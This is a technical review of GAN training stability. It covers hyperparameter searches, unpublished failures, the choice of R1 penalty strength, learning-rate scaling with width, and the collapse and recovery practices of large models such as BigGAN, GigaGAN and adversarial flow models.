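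*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven GAN losses on four image datasets, with the same number of attempts for each loss. The seven were the minimax, non-saturating, least-squares and Wasserstein losses, WGAN-GP, DRAGAN and BEGAN. DRAGAN penalises the discriminator's slope near the real data, and BEGAN's discriminator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input. Every loss used the same architecture, which resembled DCGAN, except for BEGAN's autoencoder.

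For each loss and dataset, Lucic and colleagues followed the same procedure:

1. Draw 100 random settings from wide ranges. The learning rate, shared by both networks, ran from 0.00001 to 0.01 and β1 from 0 to 1. The discriminator made one or five updates per generator step, with or without batch normalisation. Some losses had a further setting, such as a penalty strength.
2. Train each setting for 20 to 100 passes through the data, compute the FID every five passes, and keep the lowest value.
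3. Retrain the winning setting from 50 random starts, and report the mean and standard deviation without outliers.

Reproducing the study would take about 6.85 years on a single GPU. The final FIDs were:

| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 9.8 ± 0.9 | 29.6 ± 1.6 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 65.6 ± 4.2 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
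| Least-squares | 7.8 ± 0.6 | 30.7 ± 2.2 | 87.1 ± 47.5 | 53.9 ± 2.8 |
| Wasserstein | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 ± 0.4 | 27.7 ± 1.2 | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 42.3 ± 3.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 22.9 ± 0.9 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 38.9 ± 0.9 |

No loss was best on every dataset. WGAN-GP had by far the lowest FID on CelebA but the highest on MNIST. Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any loss consistently outperformed the non-saturating loss from 2014. In their table, however, the Wasserstein loss had a lower mean FID than the non-saturating loss on all four datasets, although by only 0.1 on MNIST.

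Tuning often mattered more than the choice of loss. With its recommended settings and Adam, the Wasserstein GAN had an FID of 154.5 on CIFAR-10 and 97.9 on CelebA. The search reduced these to 55.2 and 41.3. On CIFAR-10, the search improved FID by 99 points, while switching from the non-saturating to the Wasserstein loss improved it by only 3.3. The recommended settings came from work with other networks, so part of the improvement came from adapting them to a new architecture.

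Lucic and colleagues also resampled their 100 runs to estimate the best FID that a smaller search would find. A weaker loss could beat a stronger one if it was tuned with more runs. When there were few runs, the results varied too much for any statistically significant comparison.

### What the search did not measure

The procedure measures the quality that a GAN can reach, not whether its parameters converge. Each CIFAR-10 run lasted 100 passes and was scored by the best of 20 FID measurements. A run that reached 58 after 60 passes and collapsed soon afterwards would receive the same score as one that stayed at 58 to the end.

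Removing outliers hides failures too. Lucic and colleagues flagged the least-squares loss on MNIST and CelebA for significant outliers, which usually meant severe mode collapse or failed training. They did not publish an exact failure rate for each combination, only a category for failures of up to 20%. On CIFAR-10, the least-squares scores had a mean of 87.1 and a standard deviation of 47.5. One standard deviation below the mean would be 39.6, far better than any other loss achieved, so most of the spread probably comes from very bad runs. All of these runs used the best settings from the search and differed only in their random start.

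The best GANs from the search did not match the data distribution either. Lucic and colleagues measured an FID of about 5.2 between real CIFAR-10 training images and real test images, roughly a tenth of the best GAN's score. They also trained the GANs on simple pictures of triangles, which let them estimate how many generated images were valid and how much of the real variety the generator covered. Many of the models had trouble scoring well on both measures, even after a search.

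### How publishing the winner hides failures

Suppose that 5% of the settings in a search range produce a good GAN. The figure is invented, but it makes the effect of searching easy to calculate. If the tries are independent, the chance of finding at least one good setting in n tries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. With 20 tries it is 64%, and with 100 tries it is 99.4%. Other success rates give:

| Share of settings that work | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
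|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | almost 100% |

Trying more hyperparameter settings can make up for a worse algorithm. A team that tries 100 settings of a method that works for 1% of them has about the same chance of success as a team that tries 20 settings of a method that works for 5%.

Now suppose that 100 teams each try 20 settings, and each setting has a 5% chance of working. About 64 teams find a good GAN and publish it, and the other 36 give up. Readers see 64 successes and no failures, although about 1,900 of the 2,000 runs failed. Experienced teams choose better settings than a random draw, but they learned how partly from earlier failures they did not publish.

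Choosing the best random start has a similar effect. The non-saturating GAN averaged an FID of 58.5 on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If its scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 50 runs would be about 54.2, which is lower than the Wasserstein GAN's average of 55.2. Comparing the best non-saturating run with a typical Wasserstein run would therefore reverse the ranking. Lucic and colleagues recommended comparing the distribution of the best scores at a fixed budget instead of a single lowest FID.

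Few teams disclose how many training runs they needed. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020) reports 3,387 runs and about 144 years of single-GPU time. The paper introduced StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 that randomly alters the images shown to the discriminator to keep it from memorising a small dataset. Of the runs, 960 (28%) produced the figures in the paper. The developers used 251 to set up and tune the baselines, and lost 255 to bugs and hardware problems. Most of the remaining runs explored ideas or tested the code for release. The total therefore shows how much experimentation can precede a published GAN, rather than how many runs failed.

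### What tuning can and cannot change

A hyperparameter search may find settings at which training is locally stable. For example, the penalised Dirac-GAN is stable only if the learning rate is low enough for the penalty strength, and trying enough combinations will find such a pair without using the formula that relates them. Large GANs may have similar conditions that nobody can calculate in advance, in which case researchers can find stable settings by trial and error instead.

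Tuning also balances how fast the two networks learn. Their learning rates, the number of discriminator updates per generator step and the penalty strength all affect how quickly the discriminator responds to a change in the generator. Heusel and colleagues' results with separate learning rates showed that theory does not reliably predict the right balance.

Choosing when to stop is different because it does not require stable training. A run that will eventually collapse can pass through weights that produce excellent images, and a regular FID check finds them. BigGAN, a large image generator from 2018, used weights saved before its training collapsed.

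A hyperparameter search can't succeed if every setting in it is unstable. With simultaneous steps, the unpenalised Dirac-GAN doesn't converge at any setting. Huang and colleagues' failed search over R1 strengths on Stacked MNIST may be a similar case, although another learning rate or architecture might have made R1 sufficient.

Tuning a GAN can change its objective. The penalty strength is a hyperparameter, but raising it from zero adds a term to the discriminator's loss and creates a different game. When a search over penalty strengths makes an unstable GAN stable, both the search and the penalty are responsible.

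### Choosing the penalty strength in practice

For the StyleGAN series, the setting that most needs adjusting for each dataset is γ, the strength of the R1 penalty. The developers of StyleGAN2-ADA searched a grid of 16 values from 0.001 to 100 for each training configuration, and the best value ranged from 0.01 to 10. It rose roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. They therefore recommended starting from

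γ₀ = 0.0002·N/M

where N is the number of pixels and M the batch size, and then trying values between γ₀/5 and 5γ₀. This range covers only four or five values of the original grid. The formula compares with the values they chose as follows:

| Data | Image size | Batch size | First guess γ₀ | Value after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 64 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| FFHQ faces | 256 × 256 | 64 | 0.20 | 1 |
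| Animal faces | 512 × 512 | 64 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Faces in artworks | 1024 × 1024 | 32 | 6.6 | 2 |

All four values lie within the recommended range, although the one for FFHQ is almost at its upper edge. The developers presumably fitted the formula to these searches, so this agreement is not an independent test. The formula's guess can also be several times too high or too low, and nothing in the formula indicates which.

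NVIDIA, the company behind StyleGAN, requires users of the later StyleGAN3 to specify γ, the batch size and the number of GPUs, and advises choosing them with care. *Training configurations*, a guide for an image generator built on StyleGAN3's code, recommends starting with the γ given for the closest listed case (0.5 at 128 × 128 pixels, 2 at 256 × 256, 8 at 512 × 512 and 32 at 1024 × 1024), then trying a quarter, half, twice and four times that value and keeping whichever gives the lowest FID. A smaller batch usually needs a larger γ, a lower learning rate for the discriminator, or both.

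Even this short search of five γ values would take about four weeks on eight V100 GPUs, because one full run at 512 × 512 pixels takes about five days and 14 hours, according to the guide. The samples usually look reasonable after a fifth of a full run. Stopping the weaker runs at that point would save time, but it risks keeping a run that later becomes unstable.

The StyleGAN2-ADA paper reports that the best learning rate was generally the highest one that did not make training unstable. Training this close to instability may explain why a good configuration can break after a small change. When the researchers replaced R1 with the WGAN-GP penalty in their baseline, training became quite unstable, and they had to lower the learning rate from 0.0025 to 0.001 and turn off two techniques for saving computation.

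### Which settings transfer to new data

Searching on one dataset and reusing the results on others takes less compute. Lucic and colleagues tested this by narrowing their ranges to what had worked on Fashion-MNIST and drawing 50 new settings per loss. They fixed β1 at 0.5 and the discriminator at one update per generator step, and limited the learning rate to between 0.0001 and 0.001. The narrower ranges transferred well to the other datasets for the non-saturating GAN but less well for the Wasserstein GAN. The Wasserstein GAN's better scores in the wide search therefore depended more on tuning it for each dataset.

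Lucic and colleagues fixed the momentum parameter β1 because it did not seem to have a significant effect on any loss on Fashion-MNIST, whereas Feng and colleagues found a large effect. The results are compatible, since Feng and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed while Lucic and colleagues varied it by a factor of 1,000. A real effect of momentum could easily be missed among 100 runs whose learning rates differ that much. The two studies also used different networks and datasets.

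The penalty strength, γ, transfers poorly between architectures. Mescheder and colleagues used γ = 10 for faces, for photographs of scenes at 256 × 256 pixels, and for CIFAR-10. StyleGAN2-ADA used 0.01 for CIFAR-10, a thousandth of that value. Someone who copied a published γ but not the network, learning rate and batch size could be very far from a good value.

A feature that helps on one dataset can hurt on another. Three features of StyleGAN2 are highly beneficial on larger images: a regulariser that mixes the styles of two images, another that smooths the generator's response to its input, and residual connections in the discriminator. Turning all three off considerably improved FID on CIFAR-10. The developers found this "somewhat alarming" because it suggests that conclusions drawn from CIFAR-10 may not hold elsewhere. The same caution applies to the findings of Lucic and colleagues,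 who tested only small images and one main architecture.

### Retuning R3GAN for a small medical dataset

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Scarcity*, trained R3GAN on only about 3,600 time-lapse images of human embryos. They resized the images to 256 × 256 pixels and started from the settings for FFHQ faces of the same size.

Pan and colleagues shortened the run to 300,000 images. They let R3GAN's warm-up, the period in which γ and other settings move gradually to their final values, take 20% of it. The FID never fell below 250. They then changed the schedule in stages:

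| Schedule | Best FID |
|---|---|
| Warm-up over 20% of the run, γ from 150 to 15 | about 259 |
| All settings kept almost at their initial values | 106 |
| Warm-up stretched to 150% of the run, γ from 150 towards 15 | 70 |
| γ fixed at 75 | 66.7 |
| γ rising from 15 towards 150 | 60.0 |
| γ rising from 7 towards 75, with more altered images | 57 |
| γ rising from 5 towards 40, with training extended to 750,000 images | 36 |

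A warm-up of 150% means training ends when the schedule is two thirds complete. In the last row, γ would have reached about 31 instead of 40.

In the second row, the FID dropped quickly to 106 and then rose before the end of training, so stopping at the lowest FID would have given a better model than the final one. In the last run, the FID fell smoothly to 36 and both losses were steady.

Pan and colleagues explain the reversed schedule by overfitting. With so few images, the discriminator soon memorises the training set and becomes overconfident. If γ falls at that point, the discriminator overwhelms the generator, whereas a rising γ restrains the discriminator more as that risk grows. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not separate it from other possible causes. A lower γ early in training seems to have helped too, and the last step changed both γ and the length of the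 run. Pan and colleagues repeated one comparison of warm-up schedules with new random starts and got the same ranking, but most of the other improvements come from single runs.

The initial γ had to fall to a thirtieth of its old value even though the embryo images had the same number of pixels as the faces, so StyleGAN's formula could not have predicted the change. *High Fidelity Synthetic Face Generation for Rosacea Skin Condition from Limited Data* (2023) describes a similar approach that mainly changed γ and used an even smaller dataset of 300 images.

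The tuned GAN was useful, although it is still uncertain why it worked. Embryos spend little time at the three-cell stage, so few images show it. A classifier trained on the original data recognised only 6% of those images. After Pan and colleagues balanced the dataset with images from the GAN, the classifier recognised 69%.

### Setting the learning rate by network width

A hyperparameter search becomes impractical when each run is very large. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, trained a GAN for about 18 days on eight GPUs. Trying 100 settings at that size would take almost five years on the same GPUs. Instead, they tuned a small model and used a rule to set the learning rate of larger ones.

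Hyun and colleagues' GAN, called GAT, uses transformers for both networks and generates a compressed version of each image, which a separate pretrained network decodes. It uses the paired loss and an approximate form of the R1 and R2 penalties from R3GAN. When they enlarged the model without changing its settings, training often diverged.

They attribute this to wider networks changing their outputs more at each step. Consider a single layer with C inputs x, weights w and output w·x. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output and h the learning rate, a gradient step changes the weights by −hgx. The output for the same input then changes by

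−hg‖x‖²

Normalisation keeps each input's average square near 1, so ‖x‖² is about C. Doubling the width therefore doubles the change in the output, and halving the learning rate cancels the effect. The rule is

learning rate = base learning rate × (base width / new width)

Hyun and colleagues derived this for plain gradient descent but trained with a variant of Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient. The argument still roughly holds, because if Adam moves every weight by about h in the direction that changes the output, the total change is proportional to hC.

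With a base learning rate of 0.0004 for the smallest model, the results on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels were:

| Model | Width | Learning rate | FID after 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 384 | 0.0004 | 15.24 |
| Base | 768 | 0.0002 | 9.53 |
| Large | 1,024 | 0.00015 | 4.60 |
| Extra-large | 1,152 | 0.000133 | 4.02 |

The extra-large model reached an FID of 2.18 after 60 passes through the data, while the best one-step diffusion-type model in the comparison reached 3.43 after 240 passes.

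To test the rule, Hyun and colleagues swapped the learning rates of the two smallest models. The small model's FID, measured on 5,000 images, rose from 22.08 to 26.41 because it learned too slowly. The base model diverged at twice its original learning rate, and its FID rose from 15.61 to 56.72. But the test compared only two rates per model, so it does not show that the rate must fall exactly in proportion to width. A rule based on the square root of the width would have given the base model a rate of 0.00028, which they did not test.

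The rule also covers only one of GAT's settings. Someone still has to find the base learning rate, and Hyun and colleagues set the penalty strength to 0.1 for the first 40 passes and 10 for the last 20. Their derivation does not cover depth, and a correction for it brought no noticeable gain in a preliminary test. It does not cover batch size either. When they quadrupled the batch size, they doubled the learning rate according to an existing rule, and the small model reached a similar FID in a quarter of the steps.

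The rule let larger versions of GAT train without a new search for the learning rate, but it does not explain most of GAT's quality. The discriminator also learns to match the features of a pretrained vision network, and without this the small model's FID on 5,000 images rose from 22.08 to 38.99.

### Adjusting training by feedback

A rule fixed in advance cannot adapt to what happens during a run. StyleGAN2-ADA adapts in a limited way, altering more of the training images when it detects that the discriminator is overfitting and fewer otherwise. Luo, Chen and Zhu (2026), in *Controlled-Minimax*, apply feedback to the weight updates themselves, aiming to damp the rotation between the two networks.

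They treat training as a moving physical system whose velocity is the rate at which the weights change. A controller adds friction of strength λ and a cross-coupling of strength β between the players. They prove that, in continuous time and near an equilibrium, the velocity shrinks exponentially if λ is more than twice a bound on the objective's second derivatives.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium is locally stable, but weights can stop moving before they reach it. In the Dirac-GAN, for example, the second derivatives at the equilibrium are at most 1/2, so λ = 2 satisfies the condition. Yet if the initial velocity is the ordinary gradient and there is no cross-coupling, the weights in the linearised equations come to rest at 97% of their original distance from the equilibrium.

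The practical algorithm differs from this system. Write g_G and g_D for the gradients of the shared objective with respect to a generator weight and a discriminator weight. With learning rate h, the updates are

generator's weight ← weight − h(1 − λ)·g_G + hβ·g_D

discriminator's weight ← weight + h(1 − λ)·g_D + hβ·g_G

The friction now only lowers both learning rates, by 10% when λ = 0.1. In the Dirac-GAN, the cross-coupling damps the rotation and makes the players spiral inward, as Luo and colleagues observed. However, if we write the discriminator's score as −ψx instead of ψx, the game is the same but a positive β pushes the players outward. In a large GAN, the algorithm pairs generator and discriminator weights by their position in the list, although the paired weights have no natural connection. It is therefore unclear why the method should damp rotation in image GANs.

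The image results were good all the same. Luo and colleagues added the controller to StyleGAN2-ADA and tried nine combinations of λ and β on each dataset. After seven days of training, the FIDs were:

| Data | Without the controller | With the controller, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.37 | 2.91 to 3.45 |
| Cats, 256 × 256 | 10.48 | 8.18 to 9.92 |
| FFHQ faces, 1024 × 1024 | 7.81 | 5.46 to 7.93 |

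The controller improved FID in 25 of the 27 combinations, so picking the best of nine does not explain the whole gain. On CIFAR-10, FID fluctuated by 0.02 to 0.05 over the last day, compared with 0.24 without the controller. Luo and colleagues did not report how much results vary between random starts, and they left the stability of finite steps to future work. The best combination differed for each dataset, so the controller adds two settings to the search, although most of the values they tried were good enough.

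## Records of large training runs

Developers of very large GANs have produced good images without showing that training converged. Some saved the weights before training collapsed. Others added losses that do not depend on the discriminator, or started from a model already trained with another method.

### BigGAN's gains from scale

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, enlarged an existing GAN to see how much scale would help. They started from SA-GAN, which uses attention layers to relate distant parts of an image and spectral normalisation in both networks. The result, BigGAN, generates a picture of a requested ImageNet class. At 128 × 128 pixels, the scores improved as follows, with each row keeping the changes above it:

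| Version | FID | Inception Score | Iterations before collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-GAN, batch size 256 | 18.65 | 52.5 | none in 1,000,000 |
| Batch size 1,024 | 14.88 | 63.0 | none in 1,000,000 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 12.39 | 76.9 | 732,000 |
| Layers 50% wider | 9.54 | 93.0 | 295,000 |
| Smaller changes to the generator | 8.51 | 99.3 | 165,000 |

Increasing the batch size raised the Inception Score by 46%, and widening the layers added another 21%. Brock and colleagues suggest that a larger batch covers more kinds of image and so gives both networks better gradients. But the versions with the best scores also collapsed earliest, and their scores come from weights saved just before the collapse.

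A deeper version reached the headline Inception Score of 166.5 and FID of 7.4. These scores partly reflect the "truncation trick", applied after training, which draws the noise only from near the centre of its distribution and makes individual images better but less varied. Without it, the same model had an Inception Score of 124.5 and an FID of 5.7.

### The cost of preventing collapse

When BigGAN collapsed, image quality fell from its peak to its lowest value within a few hundred iterations. Brock and colleagues looked for a measurement that could warn of collapse, and found the largest singular values of each layer's weights the most informative. In a few generator layers, usually the first, these values grew throughout training and exploded at the collapse, though at no consistent threshold. Capping them prevented the explosion but not the collapse, so their growth cannot be the only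 cause.

Constraining the discriminator strongly enough prevented collapse, but the images got much worse. With an R1 penalty of strength 10, the Inception Score fell by 45% to about 55, barely above SA-GAN's 52.5. At strength 1, the weakest that prevented a sudden collapse, the score still fell by 20%. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network during training, also stabilised the discriminator, but the score never exceeded 70. Brock and colleagues therefore relaxed the constraints, let training collapse late and kept a checkpoint from before the collapse.

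This trade-off may be specific to BigGAN's design. R3GAN relies on R1 and R2 and still produces good images, but it does not use spectral normalisation.

Brock and colleagues also tried to rescue runs. They went back to weights from 10,000 or 20,000 iterations before a collapse, changed one aspect of training and continued:

- Doubling both learning rates caused immediate collapse, although the same rates were not normally unstable at the start of training.
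- Lowering only the discriminator's learning rate also caused immediate collapse.
- Lowering only the generator's learning rate delayed the collapse, sometimes by more than 100,000 iterations, but the images stopped improving or slowly got worse.
- Giving the discriminator more steps per generator step either changed nothing or delayed the collapse at a similar cost.

The highest safe learning rate seems to fall during training. If so, a hyperparameter search based on short runs could select settings that fail later in training.

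The discriminator had also memorised its training images. It classified more than 98% of them correctly, but only 50% to 55% of the real images in ImageNet's validation set, which is no better than guessing. The gap was similar with every kind of regularisation, so memorisation alone does not explain why only some runs collapsed.

Brock and colleagues suggest that larger datasets may partly relieve BigGAN's instability, though they did not isolate the effect of size from other differences between the datasets. On a dataset of 292 million images, BigGAN stayed stable for many hundreds of thousands of iterations, and doubling the width lowered FID from 23.48 to 13.75. At a batch size of 2,048, 165,000 batches cover ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million images about 260 times, but the larger dataset only slightly more than once.

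### Why BigGAN reached a plateau without converging

Brock and colleagues also froze one network before a collapse and kept training the other. With the generator frozen, the discriminator slowly reduced its loss towards zero. When they froze the discriminator instead, the generator collapsed at once and drove the discriminator's loss above 300, from a normal range of 0 to 3. Each network could gain by training alone, so the weights at which BigGAN produced some of its best images were not a Nash equilibrium. The same was true of the smaller GANs that Farnia and Ozdaglar tested.

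The weights had not reached a stable point in joint training either, because the same run later collapsed with no change in its settings. The growing singular values are weaker evidence of movement, because spectral normalisation lets a layer's weights grow without changing its output.

BigGAN's output quality reached a plateau, although its parameters did not converge. Getting a good model only required the discriminator to keep up with the generator for long enough and the developers to save the weights before training collapsed.

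### What GigaGAN needed for text prompts

In *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extended GANs from fixed classes to arbitrary text prompts. They began with a version of StyleGAN2 that takes text as input. Making it 5.7 times as large worsened its FID from 29.91 to 34.07.

Adding attention layers to StyleGAN2 often made training collapse. Kang and colleagues suspected that ordinary attention places no limit on how steeply its output can change with its input. To restore such a limit, they compared features by distance instead of the usual dot product. They also matched the scale of the new layers to the rest of the network, reduced the layers' contribution to the output and added weight decay.

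In addition to the discriminator's feedback, Kang and colleagues trained the generator with a loss based on CLIP, a pretrained network that matches images with captions. The loss rewards the generator when CLIP can match an image to the right prompt, and adding it lowered FID from 19.18 to 14.88. A second discriminator used CLIP's frozen image features, and the main one learned to reject images paired with the wrong caption.

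The final system, GigaGAN, had a billion weights and took 4,783 GPU-days to train. It produced a 512 × 512 image in 0.13 seconds. Its FID of 9.09 was better than the 10.39 of DALL·E 2, a diffusion model from OpenAI, but Kang and colleagues acknowledged that GigaGAN's images did not look as good. The run showed that a GAN could train at this size, but the adversarial game may not have been enough on its own, because the CLIP loss also gave the generator a fixed objective.

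### Adversarial post-training for one-step video

More recent work often uses adversarial training to refine a model that can already generate images. Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, started from a diffusion model with 8 billion weights that normally needs 25 steps per image or video. They turned it into a one-step generator as follows:

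1. Train a copy of the model to produce its result in one step, using a squared-error loss. The copy's images are very blurry.
2. Build a discriminator from the original diffusion model by adding layers that output a score.
3. Train the two networks against each other on real images, using the non-saturating loss.
4. Continue with two-second videos, using a fresh discriminator.

The blurry copy was necessary because adversarial training collapsed when it started directly from the diffusion model. A gradient penalty was necessary too. R1 requires the gradient of a gradient, which the software for very large transformers did not support. Lin and colleagues instead added a small amount of random noise e to each real sample x and penalised the change in the discriminator's raw score:

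(s(x) − s(x + e))²

If each value in e has a small variance v, this term averages about v‖∇s(x)‖², so it also flattens the discriminator around the real data. Without it, the discriminator's loss quickly reached zero and the generator produced only plates of colour.

Training remained sensitive to its settings. A learning rate of 0.000001 was too low and 0.00001 was too high, so Lin and colleagues chose 0.000005. For video, a batch size of 256 caused mode collapse, but 1,024 did not. Image quality peaked after only 350 generator updates, and longer training damaged the images' structure. As with BigGAN, the developers kept the weights from before the decline.

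Human raters compared the one-step model with the original 25-step model. The scores give the percentage of comparisons in which they preferred the new model minus the percentage in which they preferred the old one:

| Output | Visual fidelity | Structural integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Images | +37.2 | −13.1 |
| Videos | +10.4 | −38.5 |

The one-step model also followed text prompts less closely. Lin and colleagues suspect that the generator has too little capacity to switch sharply between different kinds of image, so it sometimes produces a faulty mixture of them. The method was still a large practical advance, because they knew of no earlier model that could generate 1280 × 720 video in one step.

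### A transport term that selects one solution

In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a GAN from scratch with standard transformers. They attribute much of the instability of GANs to the lack of a single target. Suppose the data are −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the noise is standard normal. The generator can map negative noise to −1 and positive noise to 1, or do the reverse. Both mappings match the data perfectly, so the usual GAN loss is the same for both, and training can drift from one towards the other.

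To select one, Lin and colleagues gave the noise as many dimensions as the data and added an optimal-transport term to the generator's loss:

λ·E[‖G(z) − z‖²]/n

Here n is the number of dimensions. The term favours outputs close to the noise they came from. In the example, the average squared distance is about 0.40 for the first generator and 3.60 for the second, so the term selects the first. For normally distributed noise, a theorem by Brenier guarantees that exactly one map reproduces the data at the lowest average squared distance.

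After 20 passes through ImageNet, the smallest model without this term had diverged at all three gradient-penalty strengths, with FIDs of 172 to 178. With λ = 0.2 and the best penalty strength, its FID was 53.9. All of these runs used a paired loss and approximate R1 and R2 penalties, much like R3GAN, so this combination does not stabilise every architecture.

The term has to weaken during training, because it also pulls the generator towards copying its noise. The FID after 100 passes was 29.4 with λ fixed at 0.2, and 8.51 when λ fell gradually to 0.01.

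The term may also help for a reason other than selecting one solution. In the Dirac-GAN, only one generator output matches the data, so there is nothing to select. But if the noise averages zero, the transport term adds −2λθ to the generator's update, and the eigenvalues become

−λ ± √(λ² − f′(0)²)

The transport term provides the same damping as R1 at strength γ = 2λ, but acts on the generator rather than the discriminator. In a large model, it could therefore stabilise training by damping rotation, by removing alternative solutions or by both. Comparing runs with and without the term does not separate these effects.

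Even with the transport term, the largest standard model needed several interventions to reach its best score:

| Stage | Total passes | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 90 | 5.88 |
| Lower learning rate, generator reset to its averaged weights after each pass | 110 | 4.81 |
| Still lower learning rate, discriminator reloaded from an earlier checkpoint | 120 | 3.98 |
| Altered training images and guidance from a classifier | 125 | 2.38 |

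When training stalled, Lin and colleagues tried a few earlier discriminator checkpoints by hand. They found that using separate learning rates for the two networks did not help. The generator with averaged weights was consistently much better than the current one, which suggests that the weights were still fluctuating.

A 112-layer generator trained in the same way reached an FID of 1.94. For comparison, Lin and colleagues list an FID of 2.96 for GAT after 40 passes. GAT's developers, who set its learning rate according to network width, report 2.18 after 60 passes.

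### The continuous version

In *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied adversarial training to flow-matching models, which generate an image in many small steps. Training mixes an image x with noise z to get (1 − t)x + tz, and the network learns the velocity z − x at which the mixture changes with t. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and follows the predicted velocities backwards. Flow matching normally uses a squared-error loss, but Lin and colleagues instead trained a discriminator to tell real velocities from predicted ones.

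In theory, each mixture has one correct average velocity, so the generator has a definite target. Lin and colleagues started from two pretrained models, SiT and JiT. They used no gradient penalty and set the weight of the transport term to zero. At first they trained only the discriminator, and then gave it 16 updates for every generator update. The FIDs on ImageNet, without guidance, were:

| Model | Before | After 10 more passes of flow matching | After 10 passes of adversarial training |
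|---|---|---|---|
| SiT | 8.26 | 8.64 | 3.63 |
| JiT | 7.17 | 9.30 | 3.57 |

The middle column serves as a control and shows that more training with the old loss did not produce the gain. The gains were smaller with guidance. SiT's best FID fell from 2.06 to 1.53, and JiT's only from 1.86 to 1.80.

Training from scratch was harder. A smaller model did best with a transport term that weakened over time, but it still converged more slowly than with ordinary flow matching.

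### Few repeated runs and missing failures

Large training runs are expensive, so researchers rarely repeat them. Training GigaGAN from eight random starts would take more than 38,000 GPU-days. Brock and colleagues did train their main BigGAN versions from eight random starts, and they also listed many techniques that failed. For example, they could not keep BigGAN stable for more than a few thousand iterations with the Wasserstein loss.

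Such lists are uncommon, and most failed attempts to train GANs, large or small, go unpublished. The comparisons also change several things at once. GigaGAN's last step, for example, combined a wider network with a much longer run and larger batches. The three most recent studies all came from one group at ByteDance, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Whether pretraining brings a GAN close to equilibrium

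The local convergence theorems assume that training starts near an equilibrium, and starting from a pretrained model might satisfy this assumption. This is an inference, because the experiments compare image quality and stability, not distance from an equilibrium.

The continuous flow models fit this idea best. These models trained well from pretrained weights without a gradient penalty or a transport term. When Lin and colleagues trained a model from scratch and moved its settings closer to those used for post-training, the results got worse. They suspect they made the change too early, which would make sense if those settings work only near a solution.

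The one-step video model fits less well. Its starting point was blurry and not close to the data in quality, with an FID of 119.6 on one set of image prompts, compared with 27.9 after adversarial training. Lin and colleagues needed a penalty to prevent collapse, and the images got worse after 350 updates instead of settling. If the generator has too little capacity to match the data, as they suspect, the equilibrium that the theorems for R1 assume does not exist.

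The theorems also require both networks to start near the equilibrium. Pretraining the generator does not give the discriminator the right scores, which may be why the continuous method first trains the discriminator alone.

Pretraining could help in other ways, such as making generated images overlap more with real ones or giving the discriminator useful features. To test the idea directly, researchers could train the same GAN twice with identical settings, once from pretrained weights and once from random weights. In both runs, they could measure the joint gradient norm and the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, and check whether the weights settle.
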